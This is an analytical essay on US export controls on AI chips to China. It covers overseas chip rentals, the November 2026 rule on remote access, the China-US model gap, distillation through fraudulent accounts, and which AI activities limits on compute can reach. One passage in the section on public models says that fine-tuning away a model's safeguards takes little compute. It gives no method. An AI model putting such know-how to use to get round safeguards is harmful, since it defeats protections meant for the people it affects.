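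A ChinaTalk article questions whether Chinese firms can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data to another country and back. A reader who commented on the article disagreed, probably rightly. During training, the chips exchange results inside the data centre. The engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou only send instructions and check on progress, so a delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference to a job that takes weeks. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance have in fact trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

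### The largest known arrangements

ByteDance appears to be the biggest customer. ChinaTalk says the largest source of uncertainty in its estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Nvidia through another operator, Aolani Cloud. Some of this capacity would probably exist even without export controls, because ByteDance owns TikTok and has to serve users worldwide.

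Tencent's largest known deal is better documented. In December 2025 it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, Tan reports. Those chips have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s. At the utilisation DeepSeek achieved with V3, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Finishing the same run in that time would take about 52,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, even if they reached the same utilisation.

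The price comes to $80,000 per chip. Tan writes that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have often reserved capacity for five to seven years. If Tencent's contract runs for five, it pays about $1.83 per chip-hour, less than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for the much weaker H800. If it runs for two, Tencent pays $4.57. So if the contract is long, the controls on physical exports added very little to the cost of this part of Tencent's compute.

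Alibaba also rents chips in Southeast Asia. The size of its capacity there is not public, though ChinaTalk included a range for Alibaba's projects in the region. Smaller companies have also rented chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science.

Rentals on INF Tech's scale seem to matter, although Tan relays an argument that they hardly do, because 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, INF Tech could have repeated DeepSeek's V3 run in about 20 days, and would have needed only about seven times as many chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months.

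At least eleven organisations linked to the Chinese state have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, according to Tan. Renting is less useful for weapons that must carry their own chips, but it would suit intelligence analysis.

### The rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November and creates two separate licence requirements.

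One licence requirement depends on who will use the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The requirement also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies to indirect access too, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to an intermediary that serves a Chinese company.

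Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. The exception is shipments to companies with an American parent, which are exempt if the exporter reports them.

Oracle can still send chips to Malaysia without a destination licence because it is American. Tencent's Japanese provider does not need one either, because Japan is not one of the five countries covered by that requirement. But supplying either company with chips for a large Chinese customer now requires a licence under the rule on users.

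Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips serving Chinese companies at one data centre or several linked ones. That works out to about 760 H100s or 200 B300s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about 50 times the limit, and INF Tech's cluster was more than seven times.

A developer with 760 H100s could train a model like V3 in five months, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 13 years. The limit therefore allows research and small-scale development but makes frontier training impractical at any one site.

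A company might still rent just under the limit from many unconnected data centres. This would suit inference much better than training, because in inference each site can run its own copy of the model. The rule treats data centres as linked if they share resources and balance work as one system, so the copies would have to run quite independently. Chinese companies could also use shell companies to hide their identity, a problem Tan raised before the rule came out. The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to check their customers' direct and indirect owners.

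The bureau will consider licence applications case by case, which makes the rule's effect hard to predict. According to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau normally writes its own rules. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the bureau's parent, the Commerce Department, had recently resisted blacklisting Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, while four other agencies were in favour. Given that resistance, the department might grant licences generously, or it might be strict to avoid more criticism.

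Operators that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and can continue existing rentals in the meantime. Those that continue without one after that may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that has finished building and has years left on a profitable contract.

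An operator that starts serving Chinese companies after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Chips built into a foreign-made server are not exempt. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chip sales to those countries.

### Uses and places the rule leaves out

The rule does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance can therefore keep renting advanced chips to recommend videos on TikTok. This is the clearest official acknowledgement that much of Chinese AI is not the target of the controls.

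The exemption may be difficult to police, since a GPU used to recommend videos can be used to train a language model hours later. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, although Tan notes that they technically could. An operator relying on the exemption would need a way to know that ByteDance was still using the chips for the same work.

The rule otherwise covers both training and inference. The bureau says it wants to prevent companies from using this computing power to train or run advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. An operator that rents thousands of chips to a Chinese company therefore needs a licence even if the company trained its model in China and uses the chips only to answer chatbot users abroad.

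Data centres in the United States appear to remain outside the rule. Selling a chip to an American company for domestic use isn't an export, so the bureau has little power over who rents it afterwards. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably rent some compute in the United States, but prefer other countries because American authorities can gather intelligence more easily at home. Now that renting elsewhere is harder, Chinese firms have more reason to rent in the United States.

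Congress has considered closing this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would define remote use of controlled technology as an export. The bureau could then require licences from cloud companies both in the United States and abroad. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Tan reported in May 2026 that a revised version had passed the House with support from both parties. It would allow the bureau to restrict rentals but would not require it to do so.

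### What companies did in the first weeks

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, gave his warning about delayed models on an investor call two days after the government released the rule. Chan quotes him as saying that everyone would have less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China". Kok and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Alibaba also said it was still assessing the effects.

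These statements suggest that the controls now constrain both companies, because a rule on renting advanced chips could disrupt a company's plans only if it had a use for them. They are less reliable evidence of how large the effect will be. Lau's emphasis on "everyone" reassured investors that Tencent would not fall behind its Chinese rivals. A company may also overstate the effect to excuse a late model, or understate it to avoid frightening shareholders. A company whose suppliers still hope for a licence also has a reason not to draw attention to how much it rents.

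Alibaba may lose capacity abroad, but it also designs its own chips and rents compute to other Chinese companies, which will probably pay more if supply falls. Its capital spending rose 60% from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the quarter that ended in September, so any cut would follow very rapid growth.

Suppliers and lenders have less reason to exaggerate, and some acted immediately. Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst, told Kok and colleagues that at least two companies building servers with Nvidia chips had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The loan could buy up to 12,000 B300s at about $40,000 each, or about 30,000 H100 equivalents at 8-bit precision.

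These pauses may be temporary, however. A bank would naturally wait to learn whether the data centre could get a licence, and a server company would want its lawyers to read the rule before shipping. If the government approves most applications, the chips may arrive a few months late. Political bargaining could also change the rule. The rule appeared just before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, and AsiaOne notes that Trump had previously threatened or imposed technology restrictions ahead of such meetings.

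Chinese companies were rushing to secure foreign capacity before the rule, according to a 12 November Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. This is in some ways better evidence of demand than the companies' later statements, because they were spending money rather than explaining a setback. But Wiley Rein describes the rule as "long-awaited", so some customers may have been trying to sign contracts before it came out.

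By early December, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and the deadline for existing rentals was still more than two months away. Nvidia had also announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. A company that warned of a shortage that week may have meant chips it could no longer rent, chips it could no longer buy, or both.

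### Who stands to lose

Large companies that train their own models have the most rented capacity to lose. ByteDance looks the most exposed in absolute terms, because it has the Johor cluster and was the intended customer of the data centre whose loan is on hold. Tencent has a large contract in Japan, and Alibaba has trained models in Southeast Asia. But all three own many chips in China and can pay for more.

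Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may be in greater difficulty even if they rent much less in total. Ho expects Chinese companies to compete for scarce capacity at home, and a platform that is short of chips for its own models has little reason to offer a rival good terms.

Chinese chips are not yet much of an option for data centres abroad, although some critics of cloud controls warned that the controls would push those data centres to Chinese suppliers. Tan acknowledges that these suppliers have very few AI chips to export, and Huawei has been limiting foreign sales to serve customers in China.

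The competition for capacity could also affect firms that have never rented an advanced chip. Suppose Chinese companies eventually lose half of the million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate because of the rule. To replace that with domestic chips, they would need more than half of Huawei's expected 2026 output, and those chips would be worse for training. A platform would more likely keep its best Nvidia chips in China for training and move some of its inference to Huawei's chips or to other capacity it had been renting out.

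A carmaker or a factory that buys AI services from that platform would then find less capacity for sale, or pay more for it. The effect would be smaller for work that can run on the idle lower-tier capacity in some Chinese data centres. A company that needs a current language model would have more trouble avoiding the shortage or the higher price, even if it is willing to run that model on an Ascend chip.

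## Whether the controls have slowed China's frontier models

Since 2023, the world's most capable model has always been American. Epoch AI calculates that the best Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The controls could account for all, some or none of that lag.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

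A lag in months is the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. This measure leaves room for interpretation because companies release models in jumps. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, a score of 139.3. That is above OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6), then four months old, but below o1 (142.7), then one month old, so one could put R1's lag anywhere between one and four months.

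Another way to measure the gap is to compare scores on the same date. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank, gives the gap in points at several dates. Most of these figures were read by eye from Epoch AI's chart. The last column converts points to months using Epoch AI's finding that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

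| Date | Gap in points | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 | before the 14-point pace began |
| January 2025 | 3 | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | 9 | 7.7 |
| July 2026 | 5 | 4.3 |

The July figure compares Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 158 points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 163. Other tests also put K3 close to the best American models. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports that it ranked third on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12. That month the South China Morning Post described the gap as narrowing, in a headline over an article by Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

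Progress has probably been faster than 14 points a year in 2026, so a gap of a given size represents less time. Epoch AI finds that since January the best models with published parameters, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by eight points, which it equates to four months. That implies progress of about 24 points a year. At that pace, K3 was two and a half months behind Fable 5.

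American companies have released better models since then. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 9.5 points higher than Fable 5, which came out in June, on the company's own version of the index. Anthropic published the figures in December, and they are reported in Chinese in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Unless a Chinese model has improved by a similar amount since July, the gap has widened again. Anthropic also has an unreleased model that scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so comparing only released models may overstate or understate the real gap.

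The gap may soon reach nine months, according to a forecast in the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware analysis (Ahmed, 2026). That would be about twice the gap in July, but only two months more than the average since 2023.

### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe how China's models would have developed without export controls, and comparing them with models from before the controls doesn't help much. The first rule appeared in October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT, so there was hardly any earlier competition between American and Chinese chatbots to use as a baseline.

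Changes in the gap since then are also hard to interpret. It shrank from 26 points to three between September 2023 and January 2025, even though the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Other changes could explain the narrowing. Chinese companies had started late, and by 2024 they knew much more about how to build a model like GPT-4. They also had new chips, because Nvidia sold them H800s until the 2023 rule took effect.

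Export controls can take years to have an effect, because data-centre chips remain useful long after sales are banned and a model appears months after its training begins. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the United States banned exports of the H800 chips it was trained on. Chinese firms could also rent better chips abroad until November 2026. The seven-month average therefore covers a period of partial controls, and it would probably have been larger if the United States had blocked both H800 sales and overseas rentals in 2022.

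The wider gap of November 2025 is consistent with a delayed effect of the controls. A simpler explanation is also possible. American companies had begun spending far more on data centres, which they would have done regardless of the controls.

The French company Mistral offers a rough comparison because it could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's data, while a model Alibaba had released eight days earlier scored 139.4. The margins of error overlap, but Mistral was not ahead. Access to advanced chips is evidently not enough to put a company at the frontier. Some of what Mistral lacked, such as money, may also be holding back Chinese companies. The comparison does not show how much better Alibaba's model would have been with more Nvidia chips.

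### What a shortage of compute should cost

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the lag to expect. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A result that takes six units of compute today would then take one unit a year from now. A lab with a sixth of the leader's compute could therefore match today's best model in a year. For a lab with 1/k of the leader's compute:

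lag in months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln 6

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The lag grows slowly as the shortage gets worse:

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's (k) | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 15.4 |

By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has 72% of AI compute and China has 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. For that ratio, the formula gives a lag of 13 months, nearly twice the seven-month average that Epoch AI has observed. A seven-month lag would correspond to a ratio of only 2.8 to one.

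One reason for the difference is that the formula holds the follower's compute constant. In reality, Chinese developers also train with more compute each year, which helps them catch up with a given American model sooner. If their largest training runs grow by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes:

lag in months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln (6 × h)

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in late 2024. Kimi K3, about 19 months later, took roughly 2.5 × 10²⁵, according to Tech Buzz China's estimate. Compute therefore grew around 3.6 times a year, which gives a lag of 7.6 months with k still at seven. This is very close to the observed average, but the match is partly luck, because the growth rate is based on only two models from different companies.

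The national ratio is also a doubtful choice for k because individual companies train the models. A Chinese company may concentrate its best chips on one project, while an American company with far more chips may use most of them to serve customers. Epoch AI's share for China also leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of a million H100-equivalents for these chips would cut k to about five and shorten the lag in the first formula from 13 months to 11.

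The formula also assumes that both sides get the same benefit from each new method at the same time. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that help more as training runs grow. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of four in one of 10²⁵. A lab with less compute would gain less from such methods and fall further behind. But the effect is likely to be much smaller between labs whose compute differs by a factor of seven, since the runs in the example differ by a factor of 100,000.

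The efficiency estimate matters more. If algorithms improved threefold a year instead of sixfold, the first formula would give a lag of 21 months for the same ratio.

Neither formula depends on why the follower has less compute, so estimating the controls' share of the lag requires a guess at how much compute Chinese labs would have had without them. If the controls halved their compute, they account for 4.6 months of the lag on the first formula and 2.7 on the second. If Chinese labs would have had only a quarter more compute without the controls, the controls account for about a month and a half or less.

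### Explanations other than the controls

Chinese labs might have less compute mainly because they have less money. By one estimate, six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Paid access to models in China totalled 10.63 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one company's data-centre capacity. A company with the revenue of Zhipu or MiniMax could not match that spending even if it could legally buy any chip Nvidia makes.

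A lack of money is a weaker explanation for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which earn large profits from other businesses and could together spend over $100 billion on capital projects this year. It also doesn't explain why Chinese buyers pay three times last year's price for a server of smuggled or scarce H200s, since a company that lacked only money would buy cheaper hardware.

Revenue depends on compute as well. When Moonshot closed subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it was running out of capacity, it turned away paying customers. If the controls contributed to that shortage, they also reduced the income Moonshot could spend on its next model. In that case, subtracting the effect of money from the gap would also remove some of the effect of the controls.

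Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, and Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that the controls have already had visible effects. The best evidence for this comes from Chinese firms' behaviour and the hardware they can get. MiniMax's founder named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on building its latest model, and Huawei's main chip of 2026 is weaker than its chip of 2025. This evidence convincingly shows that the controls constrain some leading developers, but not how many months the controls have delayed them.

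Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips have also slowed China's models somewhat. If 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, letting them in would increase the compute inside China by a third, a gain of about two months under the first formula. If the number is closer to the 96,000 implied by Nvidia's sales figures, the gain would be about ten days.

Talent is harder to measure. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, distillation and researchers who return from American companies. A good researcher can partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments, but also needs chips to run them. Some of China's best researchers may go abroad for that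 reason, in which case the effect of the controls would appear as a shortage of talent.

Open publication probably narrows the gap between Chinese and American labs. When DeepSeek publishes a method or a model's parameters, Moonshot and Zhipu can build on it instead of using their limited compute to repeat the same experiments. American labs can use the published work too, but a lab that is already ahead gains less from it because it has often found a similar method itself.

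### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model to reproduce a stronger model's answers, also narrows the gap. It can save a lot of compute in reinforcement learning. If a developer's model solves a hard programming problem once in 200 attempts, the developer has to generate about 200 answers to get one worth learning from. A stronger American model that succeeds half the time provides a good answer after about two attempts, and the computation runs on the American company's chips.

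Distillation is a common technique, and developers often use it on their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that use American models in breach of the owners' terms. Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, which it accuses of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, according to SCSP. The minimum figures for each company are:

- Alibaba: 28.8 million
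- MiniMax: 13 million
- Moonshot: 3.4 million
- DeepSeek: 150,000

These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and they cover different periods. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release, which suggests an automated system built to copy whichever model was newest.

Even Alibaba's total is small compared with the text used to train a large model. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would add up to about 58 billion, or one six-hundredth of the 35 trillion tokens in Meituan's training run. Distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training, but it can matter a great deal afterwards, when a model learns to reason and use tools from a few billion tokens of well-chosen examples.

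The number of exchanges is only loosely related to the quality of the models. Moonshot had less than an eighth as many as Alibaba and then released K3, the best Chinese model. Moonshot may have chosen its questions better, or Anthropic may have missed some of its traffic, but distillation is unlikely to fully explain K3's strength.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. It found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output, a practice known as distillation, as China tries to offset the chip controls. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. SCSP's view is similar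 to theirs, because benchmark scores can't separate China's own engineering progress from gains due to distillation.

If distillation has shortened the gap, the gap understates the effect of the chip controls. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it asks for tighter export controls and says that Chinese rivals are catching up through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The argument is reasonable, but it also implies that denying a Chinese lab chips achieves less if the lab can obtain the results of American compute through a chatbot account.

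American companies have become better at blocking distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that Moonshot has started using Google and Meta models now that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out. Moonshot would be unlikely to go to that trouble if distillation added little. But distillation mostly teaches a model what its teacher can already do, so it is better for staying close behind the leader than for overtaking it.

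### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, and others argue that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently. On this view, the controls partly defeated themselves. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute lend the idea some support:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
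| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| xAI Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

DeepSeek's R1 scored as well as Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute. Alibaba's model scored nearly six points higher than gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained with the same amount of compute and released 11 days later.

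Neither comparison is entirely fair. The gap between Grok 3 and DeepSeek's model may reflect waste at xAI more than efficiency at DeepSeek. The other comparison uses gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI gave away, rather than its flagship GPT-5, released two days later. Epoch AI's compute estimates also leave out any compute an American company used to train a model that a Chinese lab then distilled. If Alibaba trained its model on an American model's answers, some of its apparent efficiency came from the American company's compute.

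DeepSeek might have developed some of its efficiency methods even without the controls, since every lab wants to get more from its chips, but it would have had less reason to develop V3's methods for slow links. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report on DeepSeek, replied to the claim about scarcity that American companies had already found some of the same methods and were quickly adopting the rest. His reply is stronger for general efficiency methods than for those suited to slow links.

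Scarcity would have helped China overall only if the efficiency it prompted outweighed the lost compute. If the controls halved a lab's compute, the lab would need to double its efficiency with methods that it would not otherwise have found and that its American rivals could not use. A few engineering tricks for the H800 probably fall well short of that. Zhipu's new model design is more ambitious. The company says it lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But if the design works that well, American labs can try something similar on far larger clusters.

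The chip shortage may still have long-term effects that don't show up in a comparison of today's models. For example, Chinese labs have learned to write software for Huawei's chips, which they would have had much less reason to do if they could have kept buying from Nvidia.

### Frontier models with modest training runs

American labs have also become very efficient without the chip shortage Chinese labs face. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

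The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. A reply in the same discussion notes that "most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable 5, may have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

The controls do not seem to have put frontier-sized training runs out of China's reach. Kimi K3's training run used about a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, so some Claude models may have used no more compute than it did. China already has enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, though weaker chips would make it slower and more expensive. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ operations.

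Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The final training run is only a small part of a leading lab's work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the utilisation DeepSeek achieved with V3, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations more than 170 times in a year. OpenAI uses many of them to serve customers, but even a tenth would allow 17 such runs a year, or thousands of smaller experiments. ChinaTalk estimates that all the AI chips inside China amount to only slightly more than OpenAI's total.

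This changes what the lag formula measures. Researchers achieve a sixfold annual improvement in efficiency by testing ideas, most of which fail. If American labs keep the best methods secret, a Chinese lab has to rediscover them with fewer chips. Its final training run may then be almost as large as Anthropic's but produce a model that is months behind.

Kaplan's figures also show how much progress has come after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text at the end of pre-training, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pre-training result but differ by 22 points. Kaplan attributes these gains to reinforcement learning, which is largely inference. Nvidia was legally selling China the H20, a strong inference chip, for most of the period when these models came out. That may help explain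 why the gap was so small in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model.

Anthropic lobbies for tighter chip controls, so readers might discount Kaplan's statement that compute is vital, although the company's $15 billion rental agreement suggests that it believes this. Kaplan's disclosure about small training runs is more credible because it weakens the simplest argument for tighter controls.

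### Late models at the end of 2026

The next few Chinese releases will provide better evidence. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but has not done so, according to Reuters sources cited in The Business Times. The model has roughly three trillion parameters. One source said that better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the new limits on renting chips could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

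The limits on renting took effect only on 19 November, so they are very unlikely to have made GLM-5.5 miss its original date, but they may well cause the next delay.

Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Moonshot's K3, according to reporting by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign compute. A 12-month interval would put K4 in mid-2027 instead of early that year. These expectations come from anonymous insiders, and the company may want an excuse ready in case its next model disappoints.

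Longer intervals between releases would widen the gap even if each new model came out as close to the American frontier as before. Suppose every Moonshot flagship is four months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. Just before each release, the company would be ten months behind if it released a flagship every six months, and 16 months behind if it released one every 12 months. China's overall gap would vary less because other Chinese labs release models in between, but the labs that usually do so face the same restrictions.

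If the gap grows in 2027, it will be hard to attribute the change to one measure, because the rule on renting, Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments and the crackdown on distillation all came within months of one another. Differences between companies may help to separate their effects. Anthropic counted far fewer exchanges with Claude from DeepSeek than from MiniMax or Alibaba, while Moonshot relied heavily on chips abroad. If the companies that rented the most compute fall further behind than those that distilled the most, limits on chips are the more likely cause.

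## Which AI activity a limit on compute can reach

How much a limit on compute affects an AI activity depends mostly on how much compute the activity takes and how few organisations control that compute. Moonshot is easy to restrict because it needs thousands of advanced chips at once and can get them from only a few places, while someone who needs one chip for a weekend is practically impossible to restrict.

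| Activity | What a limit can delay | What it can only make dearer | What it cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | New models and the experiments behind them | Runs on weaker chips | Models that already exist |
| Serving models to millions | Growth in users and in heavy uses such as agents | Each answer | Light use on chips already in place |
| Small specialised models | Very little | Use on a national scale, such as searching many cameras | Training the model and running it on a device |
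| Running or adapting public models | Mass use of the largest ones | A company's private copy | Copies that people have already downloaded |

### Large training runs and mass use

Limits on compute affect frontier training most. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that governments could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because hardly anyone else could pay for the chips and the power. China's experience partly supports this. Chinese labs can train on weaker chips, but doing so takes longer, costs more and leaves fewer chips for experiments.

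Belfield also assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing, from 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 to perhaps 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030, and wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. The assumption now looks doubtful for single runs, since most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. It has held up better for a company's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. A limit on all the computing power a lab owns or rents would therefore constrain it more than a limit on its largest run.

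Serving a model to millions of people also takes a great deal of compute, but a provider can spread the work over many sites and several kinds of chip. A shortage leads to queues, usage limits and higher prices. The compute is becoming more concentrated, which makes it easier to restrict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting both training and inference. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years.

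### Small models and copies of public ones

A model that recognises vehicles in drone footage might have 100 million parameters. Training it on 10 billion tokens, which here are small patches of images, would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual formula. A gaming card that sustains 30 trillion operations a second would finish in a little over two days. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 17 million times larger. No rule that leaves gaming cards on sale can prevent this kind of training, and the finished model may run on a cheap chip inside the drone.

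Many weapons don't need advanced chips. In October 2023, the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately* quoted Zhou Chenming, of a Beijing military think tank, as saying that the Chinese army's weapons ran mostly on 45- and 28-nanometre chips. These are several generations older than the A100. Zhou had a reason to play down the controls, but his claim is plausible. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the same article that the controls would affect "computing intensive" military work, such as training or running frontier models. Planning, logistics and intelligence analysis could come to depend on such models.

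The effect of a compute limit on surveillance also depends on scale. Searching for one person across thousands of cameras may take data-centre hardware, so a limit could slow or shrink that search. The small chips that detect people in each camera would keep working as before.

Public models are harder to restrict because their developers have already done the expensive training. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot publicly released Kimi K3's parameters in late July. At 8 bits per parameter, one copy fits on 35 H100s, plus more for users' conversations. Those 35 chips are under 5% of the roughly 760 H100s that a Chinese company may use at one foreign data centre before the supplier needs a licence.

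Adapting a public model takes little compute. A company that trained DeepSeek's V3 further on 100 million tokens of its own documents would need about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/148,000 of the original training run. One H800 could perform those operations in 19 hours, although the company would need more chips to hold the model in memory. Training away a public model's safeguards might take no more compute than that. Limits on compute therefore can't keep someone from obtaining the altered model, though they can keep that person from serving it to millions of users.

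### Adding up weaker chips

A buyer's total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. A per-chip limit restricts only the performance, so the buyer can compensate by buying more chips. Nearly seven H20s, for example, have the same total processing performance (TPP) as one H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the export controls do not by themselves prevent restricted buyers from combining weaker chips. The buyer pays for more servers and electricity and loses some efficiency, so in practice the limit makes computing power more expensive.

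A quantity cap limits total arithmetic capacity, whatever the chips. If a government allowed 12 million TPP per site, a buyer could install about 760 H100s or 5,070 H20s, and would gain no arithmetic capacity by switching to the weaker chip.

The choice of unit still matters. Those 5,070 H20s would read their memory at eight times the combined rate of the 760 H100s, so a cap counted in TPP would be far looser for a company that mainly generates answers. A cap on installed chips also limits only the speed of training. A developer with half as many chips can train for twice as long, unless the government counts the operations in each run.

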